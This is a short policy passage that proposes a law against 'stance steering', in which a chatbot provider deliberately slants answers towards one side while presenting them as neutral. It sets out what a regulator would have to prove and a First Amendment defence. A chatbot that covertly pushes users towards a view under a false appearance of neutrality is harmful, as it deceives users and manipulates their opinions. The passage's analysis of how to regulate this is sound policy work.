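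Stance steering is objectionable when it combines a deliberate slant with a false appearance of neutrality. A law could prohibit that combination, whatever technique the company used. The regulator would have to show that the provider meant to favour one side, that the chatbot's answers did so and that users were not told. Proving a slant takes thousands of chatbot answers, which are cheap to collect, and the company's records could establish intent. Evidence that readers changed their minds would affect the size of the penalty, not whether there was a violation. The law would not prohibit a provider from openly steering towards balance, or a campaign from running a chatbot under its own name. In the United States, the law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Its best defence would be that it punishes companies for deceiving customers but leaves them free to express any view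 they admit to.
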